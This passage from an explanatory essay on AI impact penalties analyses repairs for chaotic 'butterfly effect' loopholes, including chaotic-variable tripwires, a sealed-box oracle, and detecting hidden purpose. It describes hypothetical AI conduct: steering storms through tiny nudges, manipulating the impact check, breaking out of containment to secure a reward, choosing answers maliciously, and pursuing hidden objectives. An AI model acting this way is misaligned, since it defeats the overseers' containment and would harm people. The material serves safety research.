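The designer could close this gap by giving the planner the weak model too. An agent that can forecast only ten days ahead can't choose the weather on day 14 with a single nudge. But it would be worse at any job that needs good forecasts, such as running a wind farm. This repair works only if the agent can't improve its model or buy a better forecast.

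Naiff and Goel's idea of learning impact from human ratings has a similar weakness. They treat ChatGPT as an early example. Its makers wanted it to be informative and regarded some other behavior, such as romantic conversation, as a side effect. Declining those requests was its way of doing nothing, but users found many ways around the restrictions. Naiff and Goel also worry that a model may learn to manipulate the low-impact check itself. Even if it doesn't, a person rating a plan to start a cooling fan two seconds later will see nothing wrong with it. Tests that emulate a language-model agent's tools would have the same limitation if they showed only the immediate result of each action.

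Moving butterfly effects into the baseline means comparing the two worlds under the same weather. This hides a flood that the agent caused by choosing the storm's track, as in the earlier example. To prevent this, someone would first have to separate accidental storms from steered ones, but a reliable way to do that would leave little need for the repair.

### Variables chosen because they are chaotic

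In the comments on his 2012 post, Armstrong answered Yudkowsky by proposing to add to the summary many variables that are too chaotic to predict after a small disturbance but respond predictably to a large one. The Dow Jones average might be a poor choice, because an AI could foresee how news of its own success would move share prices. He thought the index's volatility might be harder to predict.

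These chaotic variables would work as a tripwire. An agent that can't predict how its actions affect them gives them the same probabilities whether or not it acts, so it can work normally. If it learns to predict its effect on even one of them, it sees that every action would change that variable, and the penalty then leaves it no option except to output nothing.

The doubling map shows that this tripwire could go off early. The table compares an agent's power to steer with the average penalty for a harmless nudge of random size, using dated readings and total variation distance.

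| Width of the agent's forecast at step 30 | Chance of hitting a chosen bin | Average penalty for a random nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the whole interval | 1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.99 |

An agent that can narrow the result to half of the interval has almost no ability to choose a bin, yet a harmless nudge already incurs half the maximum penalty. The designer would therefore lose a useful agent well before it became dangerous, which is the right order for a safety measure.

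Other commenters were unconvinced. One called the proposal buzzwords, then withdrew the insult after Armstrong explained it, but still thought it resembled magical thinking. That seems too harsh, but the tripwire has weaknesses. It works only if the penalty uses the agent's best forecasts and covers the date the agent cares about. It also assumes that doing nothing incurs no penalty. With the published formula, adding many chaotic variables would dilute the penalty.

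Armstrong worried mainly that he might not find enough suitable variables to cover every way an AI could misbehave. He called the requirements a tall order, though he thought the approach could at least make things safer.

### A sealed box with one output

Christiano's proposal in the same discussion was much narrower. He wanted to show that butterfly effects don't make every impact penalty hopeless, so he described a case in which the AI has almost no contact with the world.

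1. The operators put the AI in a well-insulated box and give it a goal and one output register, a small piece of memory for its answer.
2. A quantum measurement decides whether the AI's actions have any effect. This supplies the baseline.
3. The penalty compares the two resulting worlds outside the box for one hour, averaging over whatever might be happening inside.
4. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except the register.
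5. After the hour is over, they take out the register and read the answer.

The answer may change the world a great deal, but only after the penalty no longer applies. The oracle in Yudkowsky's story would therefore have no reason to destroy Florida to make up for a hurricane that its answer had prevented.

Yudkowsky asked whether the impact penalty added anything if the AI cares only about the next hour, has a limited output, and is blown up afterwards. Christiano replied that an AI told to maximise the chance of receiving a reward signal within the hour might break out and kill everyone to secure the signal, and the penalty would count that as impact. He agreed that the penalty was just a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box, and that good hardware containment would bring similar benefits.

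The box provides most of the protection against chaotic leverage. The penalty's one-hour window is far too short to include a storm weeks later. But an AI that can't observe the atmosphere has little chance of aiming a disturbance, and it can't make corrections after the operators have destroyed it.

The AI could still influence events through its output register. A ten-bit answer can take 1,024 forms. If each led to an independent future, there would be a 64% chance that at least one produced a one-in-a-thousand outcome the AI wanted, and an AI that could foresee how people would react could pick that answer. A yes-or-no question whose answer people can check leaves much less room for this.

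Christiano himself was very sceptical that anyone could prevent the AI from choosing its answer maliciously, and doubted that designers could define "the inside of the box" or "the next hour" for an AI. The AI might also send out helpers that wait an hour before acting, though he thought it would struggle to do so without some predictable effect outside the box. He also wondered what people could safely do with such a restricted machine, which couldn't, for example, cool a data centre.

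### Looking for the agent's purpose

Filan was most interested in examining the agent itself. He suggested using transparency techniques, which reveal what happens inside a system, to check whether the agent is deliberately optimising for a part of the world that people don't want it to care about, such as which people make up the long-term future population.

If this worked, it would catch an agent steering a storm, whatever the summary recorded and however long the disturbance took to grow. It wouldn't replace an impact penalty, because an agent can also do great harm as a by-product of something else. Filan thought it might need several philosophical advances in understanding how thoughts refer to things, as well as a better account of optimisation. Researchers would have to know what makes a pattern inside the agent stand for a hurricane rather than a reading on a weather map. They would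 also have to tell whether the agent only predicts the hurricane or chooses its actions to bring it about.

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of AI systems, have made progress on simpler versions of both problems. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They could read from its internal activity where it planned to push the boxes. Changing that activity changed the agent's moves, which shows that the agent was using the plan.

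In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could examine neither failed.

These results are encouraging, but steering a storm would be harder to detect. Bush and colleagues knew which squares and boxes the agent had to track. An agent that uses chaos might represent the air in a form that nobody recognises, and its plan might contain only a slight change in a fan's timing. Researchers also have no known examples of such an agent to test a detector on. Finding no sign of steering would therefore be weak evidence that the agent isn't doing it.

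Outsiders could also look for purpose without inspecting the agent's internals. *The mathematics of reduced impact* starts from the idea that if an AI has little impact, knowing its goal shouldn't help anyone predict the world. In the doubling map, learning an agent's target bin raises an observer's probability for that bin from 1% to nearly 100% if the agent is steering precisely, but leaves it at 1% if the agent nudges the system by accident.

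An investigator could apply this idea by giving copies of the agent different goals and running them in the same simulated world. If storms regularly went wherever each copy would benefit, the agents would be steering them. With ten equally likely tracks, the chance of three storms all taking the most useful track by luck is one in a thousand. Detecting a slight bias, such as storms taking the useful track 60% of the time instead of 50%, would take many more trials. The simulator would also have to reproduce the growth of tiny disturbances, which learned weather models mostly fail to do.

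### One model for planning and for the penalty

A more direct repair for a weak penalty predictor is the original defence, in which the agent computes the penalty with the same model and data it uses for planning. If the agent corrupts the shared model to lower its penalty, it may spoil its own plans too. This repair takes more computation than a simpler predictor would, and the difference could be large if the summary has billions of variables.

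Sharing a model also doesn't guarantee a reliable baseline, since an agent may know a great deal about the actual world and very little about the world in which it never ran. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested how well a model can answer "what if" questions about chaotic systems, including the Lorenz model. They wrote each system as

s_t = F(s_(t−1), θ) + noise

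where s_t is the state at step t, F is the known rule for the next state, and θ stands for the rule's numerical settings. A computer simulated the system and recorded noisy observations of it. The researchers then used a standard three-step method:

1. Work out from the observations what the states, the settings and the noise probably were.
2. Change the starting state, in this case by 0.0001 in one variable.
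3. Run the system again with the same estimated noise.

They compared the results with a reference path from the changed starting state. For the Lorenz model, the paths separated at about these times:

| Settings used for the "what if" run | Step at which the paths separate |
|---|---|
| The true settings | 500 |
| The best estimate | 300 |
| Settings drawn from the range of plausible values | 10 |

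The estimates of what had actually happened stayed accurate throughout because observations kept correcting them. Nobody can observe the alternative path to correct estimates of it in the same way. The same method worked much better for a simple growth model that isn't chaotic. Aalaila and colleagues conclude that observing a system isn't enough, at least in any straightforward way, to show how reliable "what if" predictions about it are.

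The exact step numbers may not be fully reliable because the reference path had no noise, while the "what if" runs included the estimated noise. Some of the separation would therefore have appeared even if the researchers had estimated everything perfectly. But the noise difference can't explain why the paths separated so much earlier when the settings were uncertain.

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is less exposed to this problem than it may seem, because it compares probabilities and doesn't require knowing exactly what would have happened without the agent. If the agent can't tell where a storm would have gone, it can assign probabilities to all the possible tracks. The penalty then goes wrong only if the agent uses today's observations to estimate the probabilities for one world but not the other.

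For example, an agent that has run for a year sees a storm on track 3, which it did nothing to cause. The probability of track 3 is 1 given what the agent sees, but 0.1 in the world where it never ran, because chaos makes the track unpredictable after a year. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.9, so the agent would be penalised for ordinary weather. It would also have a reason to push the world towards whatever the penalty treats as typical.

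The designer can avoid this by having the agent make both estimates from information that predates its start. Track 3 then gets a probability of 0.1 in each world, and the penalty is zero. If the agent plans to steer storms throughout the year, its estimate for the world where it is on will include the results, and the penalty will count them. But the agent then has to predict its own behaviour a year ahead, including what it will do after learning things it doesn't yet know. Starting both forecasts from today would be easier, but a storm the agent set in motion last month would then appear in both worlds.

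### How the repairs compare

None of these repairs fixes dilution, except perhaps a reliable way to detect purpose. The designer has to fix dilution separately by replacing the largest single gap with a measure such as total variation distance. In the table, "worse" means the repair makes dilution worse if the designer keeps the original formula.

| Repair | Early cut-off | Totals | Weak predictor | Exemption by rule | Dilution | Main cost |
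|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More variables | No | Yes, with dates and places | No | No | Worse | Harmless changes add up |
| Longer window | Yes, up to the new date | No | No | No | Worse | A motive to suppress chaos |
| Foreseeable effects only | No | No | No | Yes, if the agent's current forecasts decide | No | A motive to stay ignorant |
| Weaker predictor | No | No | Creates it | No | No | The agent can steer what the predictor can't forecast |
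| Butterfly effects in the baseline | No | No | No | Creates it | No | Someone must sort accidents from steering |
| Chaotic variables | No | Yes, with dated readings | No | No | Worse | Good forecasters stop working |
| Sealed box | Harder to use | Harder to use | Harder to use | Harder to use | Harder to use | The agent can do very little |
| Detecting purpose | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it works | Yes, if it works | No tested method, and it misses by-products |
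| Planner's own model | No | No | Yes | No | No | More computing, and a baseline nobody can observe |
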